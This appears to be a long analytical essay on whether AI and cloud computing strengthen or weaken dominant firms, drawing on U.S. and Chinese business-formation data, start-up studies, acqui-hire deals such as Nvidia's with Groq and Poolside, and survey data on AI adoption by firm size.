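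Cheap computing helps a hotel chain with five million guest comments more than a family hotel with 2,000. The chain can work out which complaints drive guests away in each city, but the family could read all its comments in a weekend, so it gains almost nothing. A language model trained on an enormous amount of writing about travel can tell the family what guests in hotels like theirs usually dislike, which makes the chain's private collection of comments worth less than it was.

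Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes tested the model on data from 2000 to 2023, using two events that individual firms did not cause. These were the launch of AWS in 2006, which made computing cheaper, and the invention in 2017 of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which made raw text much easier to use. According to Firooz and colleagues' summary of the results, concentration rose after the AWS launch, which favoured large firms with a lot of data, and fell after the invention of the transformer, which favoured small firms.

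The second result is more encouraging for newcomers but less certain. Few firms used language models before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so most of the data after 2017 come from years when the technology had barely reached ordinary businesses. The pandemic also changed which firms grew in those years. The first result has a similar problem, since smartphones spread soon after AWS did and gave large online firms much more data. An earlier version, *Is It AI or Data That Drives Firm Growth?* (2025), presents the same two events as evidence about how firms grow. Growth and market power do not always rise together, as the example of the hardware chains showed.

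Research on China contradicts the first result. Lu, Phillips and Yang (2024), in *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, found that industries more dependent on the cloud had more entries, closures and mergers, and that their concentration fell. AI had no effect on entry, but it made larger firms less likely to close or merge, so concentration rose.

The two papers may be describing different effects of the same technology. The cloud helps a newcomer that owns no servers and also a retailer with ten years of customer records, so its overall effect could vary between industries and countries. The Chinese finding on AI probably reflects the predictive AI that preceded generative AI, but the study of Chinese company registrations covers the period after ChatGPT's release and found more small firms entering.

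### New leaders in more concentrated markets

The history of bookselling suggests that a market can become more concentrated even as its old leaders lose. In a hypothetical retail market, five chains have 10 percent of sales each and 500 small shops have 0.1 percent each. An online newcomer then takes 40 percent, three chains and 100 small shops close, and the remaining firms keep their shares. The HHI rises from about 0.05 to 0.18.

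Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly 75 percent of the cloud computing market, according to World Commerce Review's *Big techs' AI empire*. Amazon and Google were start-ups in the 1990s.

People who expect AI to favour newcomers can point out that the cloud only replaced hardware. Start-ups still had to hire programmers and sales and customer support staff as they grew, which may be why the survivors needed as much money as before. AI does some of this work, so it could make it cheaper to grow a company as well as to try out an idea. If the survivors spent the money on staff they needed, AI should reduce their costs, but if they were outspending each other on features and advertising, they will probably spend the savings on more of both.

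Those who expect AI to favour incumbents reply that the early internet was open in a way that AI is not. In 1999 a company could put up a website without any large competitor's permission. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from an address to the European Parliament, warns that the AI market is forming very quickly and with few constraints, around firms that already control computing power and data. The OECD sees some competition among language model makers, where prices have fallen and the lead has changed repeatedly, but it expects the risks to competition to grow as suppliers expand into neighbouring stages of the business.

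Cloud customers could succeed while depending on a powerful supplier. Netflix runs on Amazon's servers and competes with Amazon's own video service. Renting out servers gave Amazon no films, so it still had to buy or make them. A supplier of a general AI model is closer to its customers' business. If a start-up sells shopkeepers contracts that the model drafts, the supplier can offer such contracts to the shopkeepers directly.

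## Whether AI is behind the rise in new businesses

Cloud computing made it cheaper to try out a business idea. If AI lowers the cost further, more people should start businesses, including people with no investors. Americans now file about half a million applications for new businesses a month, up from fewer than 300,000 before the pandemic. But the increase began in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

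### What a business application counts

The figures come from the Business Formation Statistics, which the Census Bureau compiles each month from applications for an Employer Identification Number, the tax number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives to businesses. Many applicants have no employees. A business must have the number to pay wages, but partnerships and corporations need one whether or not they hire, and sole traders often get one to open a business bank account. The statistics therefore count an application from a translator who never finds a client the same as one from a restaurant with thirty staff.

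The U.S. Census Bureau therefore also estimates how many applicants will hire. It treats a business as an employer once it owes payroll tax, and it uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each application is to reach that point within four quarters. Corporations and applicants who give a date for their first wages are more likely than most to do so. The bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of November 2026 reports 501,609 applications in October and projects that 27,867 of them, about one in eighteen, will become employers.

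Nobody can check that projection yet. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026), the bureau has counts of how many applicants hired within four quarters only for those who applied by December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Its projections for the AI period therefore rely on how earlier applicants behaved. If founders now use AI where they would once have hired an assistant, fewer of them will become employers than the bureau expects.

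### The rise before and after ChatGPT

Most of the monthly totals in this table come from Duprey (2026), *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, and the projections come from the Census Bureau.

| | Applications | Projected employers within four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly average, 2018–19 | 292,344 | – |
| January 2025 | 385,555 | – |
| September 2025 | 513,819 | – |
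| February 2026 | 496,443 | 28,994 |
| June 2026 | 531,423 | 29,741 |
| July 2026 | 575,501 | – |
| October 2026 | 501,609 | 27,867 |

Business applications jumped in the summer of 2020 and never returned to their old level. The 24 percent rise since ChatGPT's launch that PYMNTS reported comes from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which counted 5.6 million applications in 2025. That works out to roughly 375,000 a month at the launch, already more than a quarter above the 2018–19 average. The monthly total was only slightly higher by January 2025, but it rose by a third over the next eight months. AI tools improved a great deal in 2025, progressing from drafting text to building working websites, so they could explain this later jump better than they explain the surge as a whole.

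The number of new employers has changed much less. According to Finder, a personal finance website, the bureau has projected that an average of 10.2 percent of applications since 2005 would become employers. If a tenth of the applicants in 2018–19 went on to hire, that was about 29,000 a month, slightly more than the projection for October 2026. On this rough estimate, nearly all the additional applicants work alone or never start trading. One-person businesses can still hurt an incumbent. An advertising agency could lose its clients to a thousand freelancers, though each would take very little.

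Small changes in the monthly total may not reflect changes in how many people want to start a business. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, December 2025* (2026) notes that the IRS shut its online application system from 30 December to 5 January, so some people probably applied in January instead. In February, retail applications fell by 29.7 percent, more than the fall in the total. The bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) also reports that it no longer counts internet sellers among the applicants most likely to hire.

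### Comparing industries that can use AI more and less

To separate AI's effect from other changes since 2022, economists compare industries. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) use a difference-in-differences method, as Ewens and colleagues did for the cloud, to measure how much more entry grew in industries where AI can do more of the work.

Bena and colleagues rank industries by exposure to AI using the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by work task. They turn scores for about 19,000 tasks into scores for 923 occupations, then average these across each industry according to how many people do each job. For example, if programmers score 0.3 and everyone else scores 0.02, an industry in which 30 percent of the staff are programmers scores 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.104, while one with 1 percent scores about 0.023. Industries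 above the median count as exposed to AI.

The table shows how exposed industries changed after 2022 relative to the others. The last column allows for sampling error.

| | Source of data | Relative change | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firms | Data Axle, a commercial business directory | over 20 percent more | 4 to 47 percent more |
| Business applications | Census Bureau | 3.8 percent more | 1 to 7 percent more |
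| Projected employers | Census Bureau | 5.6 percent more | 1 to 10 percent more |
| Employees per start-up | Crunchbase, a start-up database, and LinkedIn | about 25 percent fewer | 13 to 35 percent fewer |
| Total jobs in firms up to a year old | Census Bureau | 7 percent more | 1 percent fewer to 17 percent more |

The best-known of the three results on entry, a 20 percent increase in new firms, is the least secure. The Data Axle counts add up to only about 18,000 new firms a year, while the Census Bureau's projections imply more than 300,000 new employers. In half the cases, an industry gained seven or fewer new firms in a year, so a few extra entries can produce a large percentage increase. When Bena and colleagues sorted industries into four groups instead of two, entry rose by about 5 percent for each step up in exposure, an estimate that was only borderline significant. The Census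 figures cover far more businesses but compare only broad sectors, which mix industries that use AI heavily with others that barely use it, and this probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

The estimates are also inconsistent. If there were 20 percent more firms and each had 25 percent fewer employees, new firms would employ about 10 percent fewer people (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9), but the estimated change is a 7 percent increase. This is probably because the estimates cover different firms. Crunchbase mostly lists technology companies that might interest investors, while the jobs figure covers young employers of all kinds. The increase in jobs could also be due to chance.

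Start-ups may also have shrunk for other reasons. According to a Citadel note described by PYMNTS, the typical start-up raising its first sizeable investment had four employees in early 2023, down from five, one quarter after ChatGPT's release. Few founders could have learned to replace an employee with AI so quickly, and interest rates were rising at the time.

Comparing industries cannot measure an effect that AI has on all of them. Suppose applications rise from 100 to 130 in industries exposed to AI and from 100 to 125 elsewhere. The comparison would give an AI effect of 4 percent, whether AI caused the whole rise or only that part. The Census data in the study also end in April 2025, before most of the latest jump, so AI's part in it remains untested.

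### Whether the index measures exposure to AI

The index uses conversations from December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. If AI start-ups had already formed in some industries and were using Claude heavily, their use might have made those industries look exposed.

Bena and colleagues reply that their index, built from conversations with AI, ranks industries much as earlier measures that other researchers built from job descriptions and expert judgements do. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the index scores 0.7 against one earlier measure and 0.8 against another, and those two score 0.77 against each other. The main results also hold with an index that Microsoft built from conversations with its Copilot assistant.

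This answers most of the worry, because start-ups probably account for a small part of what people ask Claude. Repeating the comparisons with one of the earlier measures would be a more convincing check, since the Copilot conversations could have the same problem. Even a good ranking by exposure would not isolate the effect of AI. Software and IT services rank near the top, so Bena and colleagues are largely comparing industries that employ many programmers with those that employ few. Any other change that affected programmers after 2022 would look like an effect of AI.

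The researchers used an AI research tool to search company websites, blogs and job advertisements for direct signs that the new firms use AI. Among start-ups founded in 2023 or later that they could classify, 42.8 percent sold a product that depends on generative AI. Industries with higher exposure to AI also had more such start-ups, and the link became stronger after 2022. These findings make it much harder to dismiss the increase in new businesses as a coincidence. However, a start-up that sells AI-made videos may be creating a new market instead of taking customers from an established firm.

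Marchesi and Tang, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, also found that more new firms entered American industries where AI can help with more of the tasks. They compared industries by degree of exposure instead of splitting them in two, and their data run only from late 2021 to the autumn of 2023. Bena and colleagues say the results fit the idea that AI makes it cheaper to try out a business. Later work scored industries by how well AI can help with a founder's early tasks, such as those in handbooks for entrepreneurs. It checked the scores against a survey of 582 new American business owners and found an increase of more than 10 percent. The two studies reach the same conclusion with different measures of exposure, but the increase in both could still come from another change in the same industries.

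### What the Chinese registrations add

Comparing places instead of industries avoids that problem. *AI as "Co-founder"* uses records of 12.8 million new firms to compare Chinese neighbourhoods with and without AI patents. It defines the neighbourhoods as 166,156 hexagons of about 5 square kilometres, of which about 10,200 had an AI patent. After ChatGPT's release, each hexagon with an AI patent gained about five more new firms a quarter than other hexagons in the same city. That adds up to about 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6 percent of all new firms in the country.

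The extra firms were all small, with less than 1 million yuan of registered capital. Each hexagon with AI patents gained about eight of these a quarter and lost about three larger ones. People who had founded a firm in the previous three years also tended to register less capital for the new firm than for the earlier one.

The researchers tested in several ways whether the link between AI and new firms was a coincidence. They found no significant rise in new firms in hexagons with unusually many patents in other fields. When they assigned the AI label to hexagons at random 100 times, the average effect was close to zero. The results also held when they excluded Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, where much of China's AI industry is.

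The economist Hui Chen, who discussed *AI as "Co-founder"* at a seminar in January 2026, doubted that AI patents measure what the researchers want, since they might just mark local centres of innovation. Only 6 percent of hexagons have an AI patent, while the comparison with other patents used a much less selective group, the top quarter. Chen also asked why AI expertise should matter if AI helps people who lack expertise. One possible answer is that people living near AI engineers heard about the new tools earlier.

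The timing also makes AI's effect hard to isolate, because China abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The hexagons with AI patents gained many retail firms, as well as restaurants and entertainment businesses, which reopening would have helped even without AI. The study allows for changes that affect a whole city equally, but reopening probably brought more new firms to a busy shopping district than to a quiet suburb.

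This matters because the main comparison uses numbers of firms, not percentages. If the number of new small firms rose 70 percent everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI, a busy hexagon that used to gain 20 a quarter would gain 34, while a quiet one would go from 2 to 3.4. If only the busy one had AI patents, the method would attribute the difference between the two increases, 12.6 firms, to AI. The researchers also compared each hexagon with AI patents to the five nearest ones without any, but those neighbours could still be much quieter. Comparing percentage growth would deal with this better.

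Chen's last concern was that marginal firms might be replacing ambitious ones. By Chen's rough estimate, the shift towards small firms reduced the capital that new Chinese firms registered by about 1.2 trillion yuan a year. Registered capital is money that founders pledge and have years to pay, so this figure does not measure lost investment. But a fall in larger entrants would make newcomers less likely to threaten the market leaders, since larger entrants are the most likely to reach a similar size. Evidence on which entrants survive and grow will matter more here than further counts of registrations.

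### Layoffs, remote work and changes in the rules

People who lose their jobs sometimes start businesses because they have no better choice. Duprey thinks AI is the most likely cause of the American surge, but also points to economic anxiety. In October 2026 unemployment was only 4.1 percent, but consumer confidence was at a level usually seen in recessions. People who have jobs but fear losing them may be starting businesses to earn a second income.

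AI could itself be causing the job losses. Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study which found that American start-ups where AI could do more of the work cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior roles. The people laid off took longer to find work and ended up in lower-paid jobs. If some of them started businesses, AI would be behind those businesses without having made them any more competitive. A copywriter who goes freelance after losing her job to AI, for example, has the same tools as the agency that let her go.

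Bena and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to test whether layoffs were driving people to found companies. After 2022, founders in industries exposed to AI were more likely than before to have come from companies whose workforce was growing quickly. They were no more likely to have come from shrinking companies or to have taken a pay cut when they started the business. This is good evidence that layoffs did not drive the founding of technology start-ups. But the sample covers only about a third of the companies in Crunchbase, and few of the people who apply for a tax number to sell clothes online or clean houses. It would also miss graduates who start a business because they can't find a job.

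Remote work is harder to rule out. It spread in 2020, when business applications first jumped, and it suits much the same computer-based work as AI. Bena and colleagues found that the extra firms in industries exposed to AI opened mostly outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital. They conclude that AI reduces the need for local investors and specialists, but remote work would also help founders leave expensive cities. Exposed industries were not pulling ahead in new business formation before the middle of 2022, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation. The study allows for how badly the pandemic hit each industry but does not separately test how easily people in an industry can work from home.

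Changes in tax and registration rules could affect the counts in either direction. Since May 2019, the IRS has required the personal tax number of the person responsible for each application, which stops a company from using its existing number to apply for more. This should have reduced applications, so it cannot explain the surge. From 2022 to 2024, American companies had to deduct software development costs over at least five years instead of all at once. That made programmers more expensive to employ in the industries that rank highest for AI exposure, and could be one reason software start-ups hired fewer people.

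In China, a company law that took effect in July 2024 requires founders to pay in their registered capital within five years, which gives them a reason to register less capital. The shift to small firms began more than a year before the law took effect, so the law cannot have started the shift, but it may have added to it.

### A design that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about who starts a business. If layoffs are the cause, applicants should come mainly from employers that are cutting staff, and applications should fall when hiring recovers. Economists could check this by linking each application to the applicant's previous wages. The IRS has had the personal tax numbers needed for this since 2019, but the Census Bureau does not receive them.

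To separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, economists could compare industries that suit home working equally well but use AI to different degrees. Bookkeepers and counsellors can both see clients by video, for example, but AI can do much more of a bookkeeper's work. Rule changes have known dates and usually apply in one country, so they would be an unlikely cause if the same industries saw a similar rise in new businesses across several countries.

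A sudden loss of access to AI would be more informative, but useful cases are rare. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, too short a time to change how many firms open.

An experiment could control for all the rival explanations at once. Researchers could recruit 10,000 people who are thinking of starting a business and give a random half the best AI tools and training in how to use them. Layoffs, remote work and tax rules would affect both halves equally. After a year, the researchers could compare how many people in each half had registered a business and how many had paying customers. People in the half without the tools could still buy AI themselves, so the experiment would measure the effect of better tools and training, not of AI as a whole. It also would not show how many more firms a market can hold, because the founders with better tools might take their customers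 from the founders without them.

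## Whether the new firms survive, grow and stay independent

Many small newcomers can take some of an incumbent's customers, but market leaders have more often lost their place to a single newcomer that grew very large, as AltaVista did to Google and Borders did to Amazon. The number of new businesses therefore matters less for dominance than what happens to the few that grow quickly, including whether they are still independent when they are large enough to challenge the leader.

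### Launches on Product Hunt

In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people announce new software products and users vote on them. Launches rose by 40 percent between 2022 and 2023, from 29,326 to 41,169, and were approaching twice the 2022 level by 2025. People working alone drove most of the rise. By 2025 their launches had grown nearly 90 percent more than those of teams, and the shift was largest for products that used to need a team, such as financial software.

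Few of these products seem to be developed further after launch. Before ChatGPT, 95.1 percent of solo launches had no follow-up post on Product Hunt within a year, and afterwards 97 percent had none. But if the number of solo launches doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number with a follow-up would rise from 49 to 60, so more products may be getting sustained work even though a smaller share are. The measure is also crude, because it counts a developer who improves a product every week without announcing it on the site as having dropped it.

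Teams held 50 percent of the places in the site's daily top ten before ChatGPT and 53 percent afterwards. The gain went to larger teams, especially those with five or more members, while people working alone or in pairs lost places. Kim, Kang and Song conclude that AI helps people launch alone but does not replace the varied experience of a good team. Some of the gain may reflect the growth in launches. The site had about 80 launches a day in 2022 and close to 160 by 2025, so the top ten went from one launch in eight to nearly one in sixteen. Teams are more common higher in the rankings, so a more selective top ten would raise their share even if AI had no effect on quality.

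Votes at launch are a weak guide to which products will earn money. The launch-day ranking combines the number and speed of votes with comments, and few voters can have used the product for long by then. Larger teams can ask more friends to vote. The voters include many developers, investors and technology enthusiasts, so a design tool may rank above software that dentists would pay for over many years. The same product also ranks higher on a quiet day than on a busy one. Kim, Kang and Song have no data on revenue or survival, and they warn against generalising from one website.

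### Growth with fewer staff

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. The firms were of the kind that might attract venture capital and had an average of 11 employees. The researchers looked at the work each firm's staff did just before ChatGPT came out and scored how much of it AI could do. They then compared high and low scorers over time, allowing for trends in each industry and state.

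Their main estimates describe a start-up in which AI could do every task. In a typical start-up, AI could do about a third of the tasks, so the last column of the table scales the estimates down to match.

| Change after ChatGPT, relative to a start-up with no exposed tasks | All tasks exposed | A third of tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 7.5 percent fewer | about 3 percent fewer |
| Chance of raising venture capital | 21 percent higher | 7 percent higher |
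| Chance of raising a late-stage round | 59 percent higher | 20 percent higher |
| Total money raised | 50 percent more | 14 percent more |

Three percent of the staff at an 11-person company is a third of one job, so the faster fundraising is the larger change. Exposed start-ups also became more likely to rank among the best sellers, but the sales data cover fewer than half of the companies, and the researchers call the data noisy.

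Cloud computing made it cheaper to try out an idea, but the start-ups that survived needed as much money in total as before. Gupta and colleagues argue that AI is different because it reduces the wage bill throughout a company's life. Yet the exposed start-ups raised more money. Investors may have been rewarding better results. It is also possible that growing large enough to challenge an incumbent costs as much as ever, and that founders spend their wage savings on growing faster.

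The study compares start-ups with each other, so one that outgrew its peers could still have lost ground to the market leader. The start-ups were also founded before ChatGPT and had to adapt to AI instead of starting with it. In one test that includes older companies, the estimated fall in staff among firms fully exposed to AI was about 12 percent at firms up to five years old and 3 percent at firms with more than 1,000 employees and at least 25 years in business. This fits the argument that large companies reorganise slowly, although start-ups may just find it easier to let people go.

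Research on coding tools has similar findings. According to a review, *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), software start-ups that stood to gain most from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, got their first funding 19 percent faster and employed 20 percent fewer developers than other start-ups. However, Impink and Wright found in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?* that software start-ups that used generative AI to develop their products raised 15 percent less money than similar start-ups that did not, especially in markets where many rivals also used it. Those that aimed at broad markets and adopted it within six months of its release raised 30 percent more.

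The results are compatible. Gupta and colleagues measure how much of a start-up's work AI could do, while Impink and Wright look at start-ups that used it to develop their products. A tool that anyone can buy gives an advantage only until rivals buy it too. Teece made the same point about products that are easy to copy.

### Survival and jobs

Nobody can yet measure five-year survival for firms that started with generative AI, since a company that opened in January 2023 will not turn five until 2028. The computer era offers a rough comparison. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, used Census Bureau data to follow each year's new American employers. After five years, each group still had about 80 percent of the jobs it started with. Firms that entered in 1978 or later held 42 percent of jobs by 1998.

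New firms replace old ones over any twenty-year period, so computers cannot account for the whole 42 percent. In the industries most exposed to automation, established firms lost ground in the early 1980s. New firms seemed to offset part of that loss later, but the estimate of their gain is smaller than its margin of error.

Esposito and Zhang found no difference in job creation or job losses up to early 2026 between industries that language models affect a great deal and those they barely affect. Their model predicts no visible effect this early, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect at all. They also note that the evidence for AI bringing in more new firms still rests on applications and registrations, which do not record how long those firms last.

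Job counts may also become a worse sign of which newcomers threaten incumbents. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* describes a study comparing start-ups built around AI with others backed by similar investors. The AI start-ups had 25 percent fewer employees, but investors valued them about as highly. A company with eight employees might therefore take as many customers as one with ten or eleven used to.

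### Where the venture money goes

Gupta and colleagues found that venture capitalists who had put the most money into industries exposed to AI made about 8 percent more first investments after ChatGPT's release, and that these investments were about 12 percent smaller.

Later and larger investments have gone to fewer companies. Carta's *Startups Raised 70 Percent More Capital but Hired 23 Percent Less* covers American start-ups that track their shareholders with Carta's software. They raised 70 percent more in the second quarter of 2025 than at the start of 2023, but fewer companies received the money. *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?*, a commentator's review of industry data, cites a record $189 billion of start-up funding in February 2026, driven by very large AI deals. Such totals are a poor guide to how easily an ordinary start-up can raise money to grow.

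Start-ups with fewer employees are not necessarily cheaper to run. *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* (Walker, 2026) reports that start-ups built around AI are growing at record rates but spending as much as ever, because payments for AI use have replaced wages. Some of the AI suppliers they pay also sell competing products.

### How incumbents absorb their rivals

A start-up that grows may not remain a rival. The OECD found in July 2026 that AI start-ups attract a lot of venture capital but that large incumbents frequently acquire them.

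The simplest way for an incumbent to end a new firm's independence is to buy it. In October 2026 the Justice Department was looking into Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Officials were asking whether owning it would give Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

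An incumbent can also buy a minority stake. ICLE, the think tank that published Fruits and Stout's paper, defended such deals to Britain's competition authority in 2024. It argued that they let start-ups raise money to grow without giving up control, citing Amazon's investment in Anthropic, an AI developer. But in 2025, when Meta paid about $15 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI, it also hired the company's chief executive.

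In a third kind of deal, the incumbent licenses the start-up's technology and hires the people who made it, while the start-up remains a separate company on paper. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024, for a reported $650 million. In *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, Kazimirov (2025) examines that deal, Google's with Character.AI and Amazon's with Adept, and argues that incumbents use such arrangements to protect themselves from threatening start-ups.

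In December 2025 Nvidia made a much larger deal of this kind with Groq, which designed chips for running AI models. Reports put the price at between $17 billion and $20 billion. Nvidia received a licence that Groq could also sell to others, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and most of its staff. Groq still runs a cloud service, but it has gone from a possible competitor of Nvidia to a customer. According to Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, it now plans to install Nvidia equipment based on technology that Groq developed.

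The form of the deal matters because American companies must report large mergers to the government and wait before completing them. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) explains that this requirement applies to buying shares, assets or control of a company. Companies may therefore avoid it by hiring a start-up's staff and taking a non-exclusive licence. The authorities can still investigate afterwards, but HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) points out that advance review is meant to avoid having to "unscramble the eggs" after a deal is completed. The rules also allow officials to disregard the form of a deal if the companies chose it to escape the requirement.

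Competition authorities have mostly acted after the deals were done. Britain's authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. In January 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American competition authorities, said it had begun to examine such deals. Three senators then wrote to both American authorities, warning that the deals could raise prices and stifle innovation (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026).

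The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid an antitrust review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). According to 许's *规避反垄断审查？*, officials might fine Nvidia but probably would not undo the deal. A fine would not return Groq's engineers to the company. Officials had reached no conclusion by September 2026.

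Nvidia made another such deal despite the inquiry. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $6 billion for a licence from Poolside, which makes AI models for programming, and to hire 109 of its staff, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026). A letter to Poolside's shareholders said the deal was not an acquisition.

Licences may also distort the statistics on acquisitions. Bottan and Gautier (2025) counted 347 purchases by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft between 2015 and July 2025. The share that were start-ups, which they define as companies up to three years old with at most 50 employees, fell over the period. The five companies may now be absorbing fewer young rivals, or they may be using licences where they used to buy.

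### Whether the chance to sell helps or harms competition

People start companies partly in the hope of selling them. Suppose investors are considering 100 start-ups that cost $2 million each. Five would become independent companies worth $30 million each, incumbents would buy another fifteen for $5 million each, and the rest would fail. The investors would spend $200 million and get back $225 million. If the government banned the sales and the fifteen were worth nothing on their own, the investors would get back only $150 million, so they would fund none of the 100. The market would then lose the five independent companies too.

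Hammarback, Nilausen and Sjahid (2025), in *Unblocking the growth pipeline*, make a broader version of this argument for Compass Lexecon, a consultancy that advises companies on mergers. They think start-ups are often better at inventing products and established firms at selling them, so acquisitions let each do what it does well. They warn that stricter merger control could suppress growth.

The example assumes that incumbents buy only companies that could not survive on their own, but an incumbent also has a strong reason to buy the other five. Suppose it earns $100 million a year, and would earn only $40 million if one of them grew into a rival earning $30 million. Buying the start-up would protect $60 million a year for the incumbent, and the start-up's owners would give up only $30 million a year by selling. Both sides would gain from any price in between, but customers would lose the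 benefit of competition.

Cheap entry makes it harder for incumbents to remove competition by buying rivals. If ten teams can build the same invoicing feature in three months, an incumbent that buys one still faces the other nine. Buying rivals works better when few people have the skills or money to replace the acquired company, as in chip design. AI may therefore do more to protect competition from acquisitions in ordinary software than among the companies that supply AI.

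*Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases of start-ups in 60 countries from 2001 to 2021. The start-ups were highly innovative before the sale, and their technology was close to the buyer's. Afterwards they filed fewer patents, and the buyers did not innovate more to make up for it. Owners may sell when their company is becoming less inventive, so patents might have fallen anyway. The fall also does not prove that the start-ups would have become large competitors. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents usually help start-ups develop their inventions.

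Germany and Austria have changed their reporting rules so that authorities see more purchases of start-ups, according to Competition Policy International. Advance notice of a deal helps only if officials can judge what would happen without it, and Nvidia's deal with Poolside shows how hard that is. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*, reports that Poolside's founders had six weeks in late 2025 to raise $2 billion for a large group of AI chips, and lost the chips when they failed. Banning the Nvidia deal would not have given Poolside the computing power it needed to compete, though it might have had a better chance with other investors. The UK government's *Investment and competition over the business lifecycle* concludes that some ventures miss out on investment even though they are no worse than those that receive it.

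## Which firms adopt AI and which gain from it

Most businesses never raise venture capital or get an offer from Nvidia. A dental practice or a regional wholesaler would buy AI rather than develop it. AI's effect on competition depends on which firms buy it and how much each gains from it.

### Use by size and sector

The best American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks it asks firms with employees whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Kent Applied's table of the results shows that the share had risen to 25 percent at the start of November.

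The next table shows why firm size matters so much. The shares of firms and jobs come from a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The rates of AI use are Willison's averages over the six surveys up to early October.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95 percent | 27 percent | 21 to 24 percent |
| 50–99 | 2.6 percent | 8 percent | 27.9 percent |
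| 100–249 | 1.5 percent | 10 percent | 33.5 percent |
| 250 or more | 0.9 percent | 56 percent | 40.7 percent |

About 23 percent of firms use AI, but weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to about 34 percent, because the few firms with at least 250 employees have more than half the jobs. The weighted figure is probably a little low, since the very largest firms use AI more than others in the top group. In the winter of 2025–26, 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026).

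Firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more (23.3 percent) than those with five to nine (21.1 percent). The smallest group includes many new firms, and Allen cites research showing that young firms are active users. AI use rose later in this group than among larger firms. Between December and May, it rose among firms with at least 20 employees and barely changed among smaller ones. In early May, fewer than 20 percent of firms with up to four employees used AI.

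AI adoption varies more by industry than by firm size. In early May, 39.7 percent of firms in information and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail. The St. Louis Fed reaches the same conclusion from records of companies' payments to AI suppliers, though these records exclude free tools and AI built into other software.

Large firms are also more likely to be counted as AI users simply because they have more workers. If one worker in fifty, chosen at random, used AI, and a firm reported using it whenever any of its workers did, then 8 percent of four-person firms would say yes, compared with 99 percent of 250-person firms, although AI does equally little for both. The actual gap between large and small firms is far narrower, so managers don't answer this mechanically, but this effect may explain some of it.

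### Why estimates range from 10 to 78 percent

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking whether they used AI in any business function. A furniture maker that wrote its catalogue with ChatGPT would probably have said no to the old question and yes to the new one. The share of firms saying yes rose from about 10 to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), so a chart that joins the two sets of figures would show AI use nearly doubling within weeks.

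No single correction factor can join the two series, because the new wording affected some firms much more than others. By Allen's figures, measured use rose from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing, which would require a factor of 2.6, and from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services, which would require 1.5. The new question also produced a stronger link between firm size and AI use, perhaps because large firms have more departments, such as marketing and human resources, where AI can help without being used to make the product. Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to peak when 15 percent of firms use AI, which is above the last old figure and below the first new one.

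The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. The first two results under the new name, 24.2 and 25 percent, are close to the last one under the old name, 24.6 percent, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many people. Kent Applied still breaks its chart at that point, which seems sensible until there are more surveys.

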